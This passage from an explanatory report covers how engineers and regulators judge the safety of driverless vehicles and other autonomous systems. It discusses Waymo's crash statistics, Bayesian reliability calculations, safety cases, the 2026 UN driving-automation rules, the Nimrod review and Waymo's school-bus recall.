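| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 percent | 79 to 85 percent |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 percent | 77 to 85 percent |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 percent | 85 to 99 percent |

The intervals are recalculated from Waymo's rounded totals, with the human rates taken as exact. Waymo plots its own intervals in charts. The last row has the widest interval because it depends on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

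Waymo's comparison with human drivers depends on several choices. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts every crash in which its car made contact, regardless of fault, unless the car was legally parked. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent.

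The average driver is also an easy standard in one respect, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo says no suitable mileage data exist for a comparison with sober drivers. Insurance claims allow a partial check on the effect of old cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied claims over 25 million miles driven by Waymo's autonomous cars. These cars had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population, and 90 percent fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

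The reductions vary by type of crash. Waymo's rate of injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections was 96 percent below the benchmark, but its rate of rear-end injury crashes was only 48 percent below. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of its injury crashes. The published totals don't separate cases where the Waymo car hit someone from cases where someone hit it.

### What independent researchers found

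*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, close to the company's own figure, and 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police.

That last category required judgement, because companies had to report even a car that scraped its underside on the way into a car park. The researchers read the reports of 736 crashes from several companies and judged that only 22 percent would have led an ordinary driver to call the police. Their results also differed between cities: there were 76 percent fewer such crashes in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

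IIHS considers Waymo's cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but it doesn't consider the federal data good enough to monitor a large expansion. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. For other companies, researchers can compare the mix of crash types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does, but this doesn't show how often their cars crash per mile. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that there is no common measure for comparing the companies' safety claims.

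Another dispute concerns which human drivers to compare with autonomous cars. Impact NYC, an advocacy group, claimed that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than New York's taxis and other for-hire vehicles, but a significantly higher rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Miller (2026) quotes the claim in his newsletter *Changing Lanes* and calls it wrong. Waymo's cars have had so few serious crashes that such a comparison can change considerably if analysts define "serious" or "involved" differently.

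### Injuries and deaths

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are in fewer injury crashes on city streets. The company's data and the IIHS study both show this, and the difference is too large to be due to chance.

Deaths are much rarer. At the rate in the RAND report, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it includes them only in broader categories. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, says that nobody has enough data "to know anything about fatalities yet" and that a billion miles will be needed.

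A calculation supports his figure. Human drivers would have about 11 deaths in a billion miles. If a driverless fleet had five over the same distance, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its expected number would be 10.5. A billion miles is therefore just enough to show that a fleet with half the human death rate is safer than human drivers on average. A fleet with a much lower rate could show this in fewer miles.

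Few serious injuries suggest, but do not prove, that deaths are also few. A car that avoids ordinary collisions might still have a rare fault that kills, and the comparison leaves out freeways, where speeds are higher.

A single death can also be hard to interpret. In Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo car in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). A count that ignores fault includes this death, which is fair as long as the human benchmark also includes such cases. But we can learn little from this death about how well the Waymo car drove.

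Small numbers also make results from a single city hard to interpret. Waymo lists a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15 percent chance of having no serious crashes over the same distance.

### Adding what the assessor already believes

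Bayesian inference lets an assessor use what engineers knew before the test, which the three-over-rate formula leaves out. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability for each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. But hardly anyone can justify a complete prior. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, an assessor is more likely to hold a partial belief, such as 80 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000.

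Conservative Bayesian inference needs only partial beliefs of this kind. It considers every prior that fits them and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give a formula that, for a test without failures, reduces to:

confidence = a(1 − t)ⁿ ÷ [a(1 − t)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ]

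Here b is the failure probability the assessor wants to claim, t is a stricter target the developers aimed for, a is the prior confidence that they reached it, and n is the number of demands without a failure.

The site vehicle's stop function needs a PFD of at most 0.002. Suppose the assessor is 90 percent confident, before any trials, that the PFD is no higher than 0.0002. The least favourable prior puts the whole 90 percent at exactly 0.0002 and the other 10 percent just above 0.002. After 415 successful stops, the numbers are:

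- A function with a PFD of 0.0002 would have survived the trials with a probability of 0.920, and 0.9 × 0.920 is 0.828.
- A function with a PFD of 0.002 would have survived with a probability of 0.436, and 0.1 × 0.436 is 0.044.
- The confidence is 0.828 ÷ (0.828 + 0.044), or 95 percent.

Without the prior belief, the supplier would need 1,497 successful stops. The saving depends heavily on how confident the assessor was at the start.

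| Prior confidence that the PFD is at most 0.0002 | Successful stops for 95 percent confidence in 0.002 |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1,634 |
| 80 percent | 865 |
| 90 percent | 415 |

An assessor who starts with 50 percent confidence needs more trials than the ordinary formula requires. The prior belief must also be about a lower PFD than the one claimed. If the assessor were 90 percent confident only that the PFD is at most 0.002, the claimed limit, no number of successful stops would raise the worst-case confidence above 90 percent. In the worst case, the possible PFDs lie just below and just above the limit, too close together for any test to distinguish.

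Salako and Muhammad suggest basing the prior on independent tests, the rigour of development, experience with comparable systems and structured interviews with experts. Choosing the prior is the weak point of the method, because raising it from 80 to 90 percent halves the testing required, and that difference may be one person's judgement. The method does at least make that judgement visible. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that high prior confidence could make the amount of road testing needed for driverless cars feasible.

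The method does not refute the 1993 arguments either. Even with 90 percent prior confidence in a rate of one per ten billion hours, showing a rate of one per billion hours takes 830 million hours, or about 95,000 years.

### When a cautious calculation misleads

The word "conservative" applies only to the data that go into the calculation. Salako and Muhammad studied what happens when a log records that a failure occurred but not what kind. Their example is a driverless car's monitor, which allows or blocks each planned manoeuvre and can fail by blocking a safe one or allowing a dangerous one.

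The missing detail makes no difference as long as the monitor never fails. In one of their cases, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions, and confidence drops below the required 95 percent. They calculated how many further correct decisions would bring confidence back to that level.

| What the assessor knows | Further correct decisions needed |
|---|---|
| One failure occurred, of unknown type | About 10 billion |
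| Its type, and that neither type can be rarer than a tiny limit | About 10 trillion |
| Its type, but no such limit for each type | No number is enough |

The last row follows from how the method searches for the worst case among beliefs consistent with the assessor's. The assessor believed that the monitor was probably very good, but did not specify what a good monitor's rare failures would look like. The search can therefore include the belief that a good monitor sometimes blocks a safe manoeuvre but practically never allows a dangerous one. Under that belief, a monitor that allows a dangerous manoeuvre cannot be a good one, and later successes cannot change this. An assessor who sees only "one failure" misses the contradiction, since a good monitor could have failed once by blocking a safe manoeuvre.

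That worst case is extreme, and many engineers would reject it as unreasonable. They can rule it out within the method if they have evidence that even good monitors make both kinds of mistake. Salako and Muhammad say that their reliability targets are illustrative and do not come from the hazard rates of whole vehicles. Whatever the targets, a company should record the type of every failure. Where the type is unknown, the assessor should calculate the result for every possible combination of types and use the lowest result.

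### Updates, new routes and repeated conditions

All these calculations assume that future operation will be like past operation. A software update can break that assumption. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* says that tests must use the software version that the claim covers, and that data from earlier versions are probably unusable for learned components, because nobody can explain what has changed inside them.

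Waymo combines miles from many software releases when it compares its cars with human drivers. This is a sound way to measure the effect its cars have had, but it gives weaker evidence about the latest release. Suppose a fleet drives four million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks, so each version covers 24 million miles. At Waymo's benchmark rates, human drivers would have about five serious crashes in that distance, so a version with none would have shown an improvement. But they would have only about 0.26 deaths, so no version would drive enough miles to show a reduction in deaths. Waymo says it uses a separate safety process, not this comparison, to decide whether a new release is ready.

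Changing routes has a similar effect. Human drivers in Waymo's benchmark have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so miles in the two cities are not equivalent. Suppose a company's delivery robots run for a total of 30,000 hours without a failure, 27,000 of them in quiet suburbs and 3,000 in a city centre. The total supports a rate of one failure in 10,000 hours for that mixture. If the company moves all its robots to the city centre, only the 3,000 hours there are relevant, and they support a rate of only one failure in 1,000 hours.

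Trials can also depend on each other. A drone that flies the same route 3,000 times in calm weather may have been tested in only a few different situations. Salako and Muhammad calculated how doubt about independence affects confidence in a claim that at most one decision in 100 is wrong. As the run without failures grew longer, the worst-case confidence first rose, then fell towards zero. This is because a very long run of successes can be a sign that conditions have stayed easy, and a system that performs perfectly in easy conditions can still fail often in others.

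### Simulation

A computer can simulate a million miles of driving much faster than a car can cover them, and without endangering anyone. But a simulator produces only the failures its makers have made possible. If it does not model how reflective strips look to a camera, even a billion simulated miles will not show that the car misses pedestrians who wear them.

The real failure rate is the rate of failures the simulator can reproduce plus the rate of failures it cannot. More simulation reduces uncertainty about only the first. If the only evidence about the second is a million real miles without a failure, that rate could still be as high as three per million miles.

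For medium containment, EASA accepts simulations of the procedures for ending a drone's flight only if they are "proven valid for the intended purpose". The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of automated driving systems, requires this kind of proof to cover five properties, illustrated here with the site vehicle's brakes.

| Property | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the simulator model, and what are its limits? | It models wet concrete but not ice |
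| Accuracy | How closely does it reproduce real measurements? | It predicts a stop in 5.0 m, and the real vehicle takes 5.4 m |
| Correctness | Are its data and algorithms sound? | Halving the time step does not change the result |
| Usability | Do the people who run it have the necessary training and experience? | An operator knows which tyre settings to use |
| Fitness for purpose | Does it suit this claim and these operating conditions? | Results for an empty vehicle do not support a claim about a full one |

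Under the regulation, the manufacturer should also estimate the uncertainty in the results and track simulator versions and where the data came from. In the braking example, the supplier could correct the model or add a margin of at least 0.4 m to every simulated stopping distance.

Physical quantities such as braking distance are easier to check this way than human behaviour. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its system in place of one of the drivers. It reports that the system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent of crashes when it replaced the other driver. The results are encouraging on a question that can't yet be answered from road miles. However, the study simulated only situations in which a human driver had crashed, so it could not show whether the system would crash in situations where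 a human driver would not.

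## The safety case, the independent assessor and changes after approval

The supplier of the site vehicle now has three kinds of evidence about its stop function: a failure-rate calculation for the electronics, records of how engineers developed the program, and trials with the laser scanner. No formula combines them, because only some are numbers. A safety case joins them in a written argument that the function is safe enough for its stated use, and an assessor decides whether to accept it. Britain's nuclear industry introduced the first formal safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and fields from healthcare to high-rise buildings have since adopted them.

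### A small safety case with a weak link

A claim is a statement about the system that can be true or false. Evidence is whatever supports the claim, such as a test result, and the argument explains why the evidence is enough. An assumption is something the argument relies on but does not prove, and a defeater is a reason the argument may fail. The self-driving vehicle company Aurora calls evidence without a claim "simply trivia" and a claim without evidence baseless.

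The table sets out an invented case for the stop function, which brakes the vehicle when the scanner detects a person within 4 m.

| Part | Content | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | At the crossing, the stop function fails in at most 1 of 500 meetings with a person | Claims 1 to 3 |
| Argument | The function can fail because its electronics are dead, because its program is wrong, or because it works as built but stops the vehicle too late | Hazard analysis |
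| Claim 1 | The electronics are dead in at most 0.0003 of meetings | A calculation for two channels, which gives 0.00024 |
| Claim 2 | The program meets its requirements | An assessment that gives it a systematic capability of 2, enough for SIL 2 |
| Claim 3 | A working function stops the vehicle in time in at least 999 of 1,000 meetings | 3,000 trials with dummies at the crossing, by day and night, in rain and dust, without a collision |
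| Assumption 1 | Staff test both channels every year | The maintenance contract |
| Assumption 2 | The vehicle enters the crossing at no more than 2 m/s | The speed limiter, which was on during the trials |

Claims 1 and 3 allow failures in 0.0013 of meetings, which is below the limit of 0.002. Claim 2 has no number because it relies on IEC's convention for systematic failures. Even this small case combines a calculation, a convention and a statistical bound. It also has one weak point, which can be seen from the table alone.

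Real cases are much longer, and engineers usually draw them as diagrams, commonly in Goal Structuring Notation or Claims-Argument-Evidence. A diagram makes gaps easier to see but doesn't show whether the content is right. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles based on Assurance*, note that companies sometimes draw these diagrams to document decisions they have already made.

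Assumption 2 is the weakest part of the site vehicle's safety case. The owner's risk calculation already relies on the speed limiter to let people step aside nine times in ten. People therefore need the stop function mainly when the limiter has failed and the vehicle is moving at its full speed of 5 m/s, but all 3,000 trials took place at 2 m/s. With a half-second delay and braking at 2.5 m/s², the vehicle stops in 1.8 m from 2 m/s but needs 7.5 m from 5 m/s. The scanner gives it only 4 m, so it hits the person at about 4.2 m/s. The stop function would prevent almost none of the deaths that the owner bought it to prevent, and the rate would stay at about one death in 200 years, 500 times the limit.

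The safety case can fail even if all the evidence in the table is genuine. Wagner and Carlan (2024) call an argument valid if its premises give enough confidence in the conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. The supplier's argument is valid, but one of its premises is false in the meetings that matter.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for writing such cases, distinguishes rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, such as a trial in which the vehicle hit the dummy. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence does not support the claim. The speed of the trials is an example, because even accurate results from them would not apply to a vehicle travelling at 5 m/s.

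### UL 4600

UL 4600 sets out what the safety case for a driverless vehicle must address. According to *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026), the case covers the vehicle, the infrastructure and the company's processes. The standard lists topics, with known pitfalls under each. Some topics are mandatory, and a company that leaves out certain others has to explain why. An assessor independent of the development team then checks the case.

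The standard sets no minimum performance for the vehicle and prescribes no test course. This suits new technology, but a company can choose a modest safety target and still conform if it justifies the choice.

UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold, each tied to a claim. The site vehicle's owner could record its speed at every crossing. If the vehicle exceeds 2 m/s in 15 of 100 crossings, the claim that the limiter fails only one time in ten is in doubt, and the owner can repair the limiter before anyone is hurt.

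### The United Nations rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. It voted twice because the countries belong to two overlapping treaties, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Under a 1958 treaty, the rules become UN Regulation No. 185, and countries that apply it accept each other's approvals. The United States, China and Canada, which are not members of that treaty, voted for the same rules under a 1998 treaty, as Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Each country decides how much of that regulation to turn into national law. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not turn it into national law.

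Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified members of the 1958 treaty on 30 July that they have six months to object. The regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them, at least 13 of the 62, object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported in June that it would enter into force in about a month.

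A guidance document will explain how to apply the rules. *ADS* (2026), on the vehicle regulation tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, describes a May draft that gives explanations and examples but adds no obligations. The working party sent a revised version to the forum for its November session and asked for a possible vote in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Manufacturers may therefore be able to apply for approval about two months before the guidance is final.

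The table lists the main duties. The objections come from comments on the January draft by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry group that still supported adopting the draft.

| Element | What happens | Industry objection |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | The manufacturer runs a system for managing safety from development to use on the road, and the authority audits it | The draft did not specify how often audits take place or what qualifications auditors need |
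| Test methods | The manufacturer combines simulation, track tests and road tests, and the authority assesses whether they are credible | The requirements extend to the qualifications of individual simulation staff |
| Safety case | The manufacturer submits claims, arguments and evidence, with an independent review | The draft did not say whether the reviewer must come from outside the company |
| Confirmatory tests | The authority may run tests of its own | The draft did not define the scenarios precisely |
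| In-service reporting | The manufacturer monitors its cars and reports safety-relevant events | The injury threshold could include somebody who buys a bandage at a pharmacy |

An audit, a safety case and a confirmatory test can each expose different problems. Before the Tempe crash, auditors at Uber could have found that the company rarely checked its recordings of operators. A reader of a safety case could have asked what happens to an object's past positions when the software reclassifies it. A confirmatory test with a dummy pushing a bicycle across the road might have revealed the failure even if nobody understood its cause.

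### What an assessor can reject without a number

GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group as saying that the rules rely less on pass/fail criteria than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring. The central test is whether the car poses an unreasonable risk. ISO's vocabulary for cars defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral concepts, so the definition gives an assessor nothing to measure.

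An assessor can still reject a case for several definite reasons:

- The manufacturer has left out a foreseeable hazard, such as a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk.
- The evidence comes from an older software version or from easier conditions.
- The simulator predicts shorter stopping distances than the authority measures on a track.
- The manufacturer knows of a defeater and has not answered it.
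- The car breaks a traffic law, which the rules forbid.

A coherent safety case with too lenient a target is harder to reject. Suppose a manufacturer shows that its cars have as many injury crashes as the average driver. An assessor can reject the case, because the rules also require the cars to be as safe as a competent and careful driver. The British Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) points out that this is a higher standard than the average. If the cars have 10 percent fewer crashes than average, the assessor has much weaker grounds for rejecting the case, because there is no agreed crash rate for careful drivers.

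GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) reports that Britain proposed that the guidance tell manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply this standard. Manufacturers could use a model driver or a description of expected behaviour.

The Alliance wants measurable criteria instead, and meanwhile prefers to rely on "unreasonable risk" alone, which wouldn't give the assessor a number either. The Alliance quotes NHTSA's admission that the data and methods for numerical performance standards "do not yet exist". If regulators chose a number now, it might therefore be easy to check but badly wrong.

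Vagueness matters more when countries recognise each other's approvals. If one authority accepts a weak argument, the manufacturer can sell the car in countries whose own assessors would have rejected it. Authorities and manufacturers began meeting in October 2026 to compare their interpretations of the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that Britain had found requirements with no matching provision for assessing them. It also reports that China has published a mandatory national standard that applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

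### Attempts to give an argument a number

An assessor who has read dozens of claims may want one figure for the whole case. A simple method is to give each claim a probability and multiply the probabilities. If the assessor is 95 percent sure of each of three independent claims, the result is 86 percent. With 20 such claims it is 36 percent, so a supplier who explains the same system in more detail appears to have a worse case.

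In a 2017 paper, Graydon and Holloway examined 12 more sophisticated proposals. Most used Bayesian networks, which calculate how probabilities affect each other, or a related theory of evidence. The proposers had usually offered only an example in which their method gave a sensible answer. By changing details in those examples, Graydon and Holloway showed that every method could give implausible results, including high confidence despite missing or contrary evidence. They wanted much better evidence before anyone used such a method to approve a critical system, though they did not prove that no method can work.

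Another proposal is to count how many defeaters, or doubts about the safety case, engineers have resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score based on this count, written as 9|10 when they have resolved nine of ten. Because every defeater counts equally, the site vehicle's supplier could list 99 trivial doubts, resolve them all and score 99|100 without resolving the doubt about the speed of the trials.

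Bloomfield and Rushby agree that confidence "cannot be reduced to a single attribute or measurement", as *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) puts it. In Assurance 2.0, engineers first examine the case's logic without numbers. They must answer every defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk, and they aim for a case that no credible new information would overturn. They then use probability, mainly to weigh individual pieces of evidence.

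One way to weigh evidence is to ask how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The claim might be that the site vehicle can stop in time from 5 m/s. A perfect record at 2 m/s is equally likely whether that claim is true or false, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the trials do not support the claim, however many the supplier runs. A single successful stop from 5 m/s would be stronger evidence.

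The method still depends on somebody thinking of the right defeater. It also doesn't specify how much confidence is enough, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) concludes that practitioners have to propose thresholds for each system. Chen and colleagues add that engineers lack practical ways to handle defeaters and remaining doubts in large cases. Assurance 2.0 sensibly addresses Graydon and Holloway's objection by relying less on numbers, but the final decision still depends on judgement.

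Researchers have also tried to write safety cases for general-purpose AI models. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applied Assurance 2.0 to part of a safety case about misuse for cyberattacks. That part included the claim that monitoring detects all novel attacks within a day, and a defeater that the original paper had neither answered nor accepted as a remaining risk. The site vehicle's supplier can define the crossing, decide what counts as a failure, count the meetings and keep the program unchanged during trials. But a developer of a general-purpose model usually has no fixed conditions of use, no complete list of failures, no agreed limit on their rate and no settled test methods. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that outside auditors examine companies' safety cases as well as their raw test results, and look at whether staff actively search for problems. These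 auditors can expose weak arguments, but they can't supply what the developer lacks, such as fixed conditions of use or an agreed limit on the failure rate.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot air pipe next to a fuel tank. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

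Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and about 30 percent unclassified, and QinetiQ had supported the sign-off without properly checking the work. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the danger and prevented the accident.

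Long service was weak evidence here. Even 300,000 flight hours without such a fire would show only that the rate was below about one in 100,000 hours. The aircraft had also changed. The Air Force had added equipment for refuelling in flight, which created new ways for fuel to escape, and seals and pipes had aged.

Haddon-Cave proposed renaming the safety case a "risk case", so that its authors would look for dangers instead of arguing that the aircraft was safe. He wanted it to be short, easy to understand and in proportion to the risk, and he wanted the people who operate and maintain the aircraft to do much more of the work. He also recommended an independent military regulator, and Britain set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. Its guidance, the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, makes the operator, who understands the system, responsible for identifying and managing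 the risks. The authority's draft rule, *Type Airworthiness Safety Assessment*, requires claims, arguments and evidence, with independent evaluation.

Assurance 2.0 includes a counter-case, in which somebody argues that the system is unsafe. This is a more direct remedy than a new name and a shorter document, which won't make people look for problems they don't expect to find. Someone assigned to explain how a Nimrod could burn would have had to list the places where fuel could meet hot metal.

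Candour also carries legal risk. The Alliance fears that American courts could use a manufacturer's internal safety analyses against it, and asks for protection. Engineers have a reason to record fewer doubts if each one can become an admission in a lawsuit. Complete secrecy would be worse, because injured people may need the same analyses to show that a company knew of a danger.

### Who checks

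| Who checks | Main cost | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer, which declares that it complies | Little time or money before sale, but accidents and recalls may reveal the mistakes | Errors that the whole company shares or has a reason to overlook |
| The authority's own staff | Experts' salaries and delays to approval | Anything the staff lack the time or knowledge to examine |
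| The manufacturer's employees acting for the authority | Government supervision, and protection of these employees from their managers | Problems that are awkward for their employer |
| An accredited outside body | Fees, and access to confidential designs | Problems in documents the client did not provide, or that a body hoping for more work prefers not to press |

The Alliance defends American self-certification by arguing that approval before sale would delay technology that could save lives, and that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the UN draft requires. If countries do lack that capacity, formal approval may reassure the public more than it should. But a shortage of assessors is also a reason to train more of them, because self-certification leaves road users to discover the most serious errors.

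Delegation addresses the shortage by using people who already know the design. But on the 737 MAX, the Boeing employees who did this work for the FAA came under undue pressure.

The Alliance wants companies to be able to use reviewers from a separate part of the same organisation, as ISO 26262 permits. For ASIL D, the standard requires the assessor to be independent of the development team in management, budget and authority over release. Internal reviewers can see everything and understand the product quickly. However, they may share its designers' assumptions, in which case their review adds little.

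Britain and its Vehicle Certification Agency have suggested that authorities could approve a driving system separately from the car, so that one assessment could serve several models. They acknowledge that suppliers might withhold information from carmakers and that legal responsibility could be unclear. The braking distance in the small safety case shows another difficulty, because a scanner that is adequate on one vehicle may be useless on a faster or heavier one.

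For a high-risk system, the best arrangement is probably an internal reviewer with full access, followed by an outside assessor whose payment does not depend on approval. The expense would be hard to justify for the smallest drones.

### What reopens a judgement

A broken assumption should be enough to reopen a safety case, even without an accident. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching run-time monitors to the claims. If a monitor detects that an assumption no longer holds, the software marks the affected claim as reopened. On the site vehicle, a reading of 3 m/s at the crossing would reopen claim 3. The researchers have so far built only the design-time part of the system, using the example of a robot that inspects a nuclear store.

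After a change, the method is to sort claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then choose which evidence to renew based on its cost and its importance for safety. If the scanner's manufacturer issues new software, the calculation for the electronics remains valid, but the program assessment and the 3,000 trials may not. At 100 trials a day, repeating them all would take six weeks. A supplier with monthly updates could not finish the trials before the next update, so it has to show which results an update cannot affect, or limit what each update may change.

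The Netherlands has proposed that authorities check how a company manages its data, development, testing and changes, instead of approving each update of an AI model again. This would let urgent corrections reach vehicles quickly, but like DO-178C, it assumes that careful work leads to a safe product. An update that affects braking or the detection of people should still need evidence from the new version itself.

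Monitoring can also track warning signs before anyone is hurt. The European Commission tested two measures on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes: the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time left before a collision. Given one crash and one piece of normal driving, the distance measure would rank the crash as riskier about 88 percent of the time and the time measure about 83 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Crashes are so rare that most alarms would still come from normal driving, so the measures are more useful for spotting a change across a fleet than for judging a single trip.

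Engineers and authorities also have to agree on when a reported problem matters. SAE International proposed that a weakness should count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity shows that it is one, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). This prevents overreaction to harmless faults, but for a new kind of failure the company may not have enough data to estimate the frequency reliably, and people could be injured before it does.

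### The school-bus recall

In the United States, drivers must generally stop when a school bus displays its stop arm and flashing red lights, because children may cross the road. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. By late November, the school district in Austin had counted 19 cases since August in which Waymo cars illegally passed its buses.

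Waymo recalled 3,067 cars in December to correct the software. No one had been injured, and the company pointed out that its cars have far fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers do. Even if that is true, it doesn't support the claim that the cars stop for school buses. A fleet's average crash rate covers millions of ordinary trips, so a failure in one uncommon situation may not show up in it until a child is hit.

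The Austin reports also disproved a second claim, that Waymo had solved the problem. The district said that at least five of the 19 cases happened after Waymo had told the district about a software update. More cases followed, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

The district's figures give a rough idea of how long it would take to support a new claim of success. Nineteen cases in about 13 weeks is roughly 1.5 a week. If bus and Waymo traffic stayed the same, two school weeks without a case would show with 95 percent confidence that the rate had fallen, but showing a tenfold reduction would take about 20 weeks without a case. A company can't responsibly leave a known danger to children on the road for 20 weeks to collect that evidence. It would have to stage encounters with buses on a test track, and keep its cars away from school routes at the start and end of the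 school day until the cars passed those tests.
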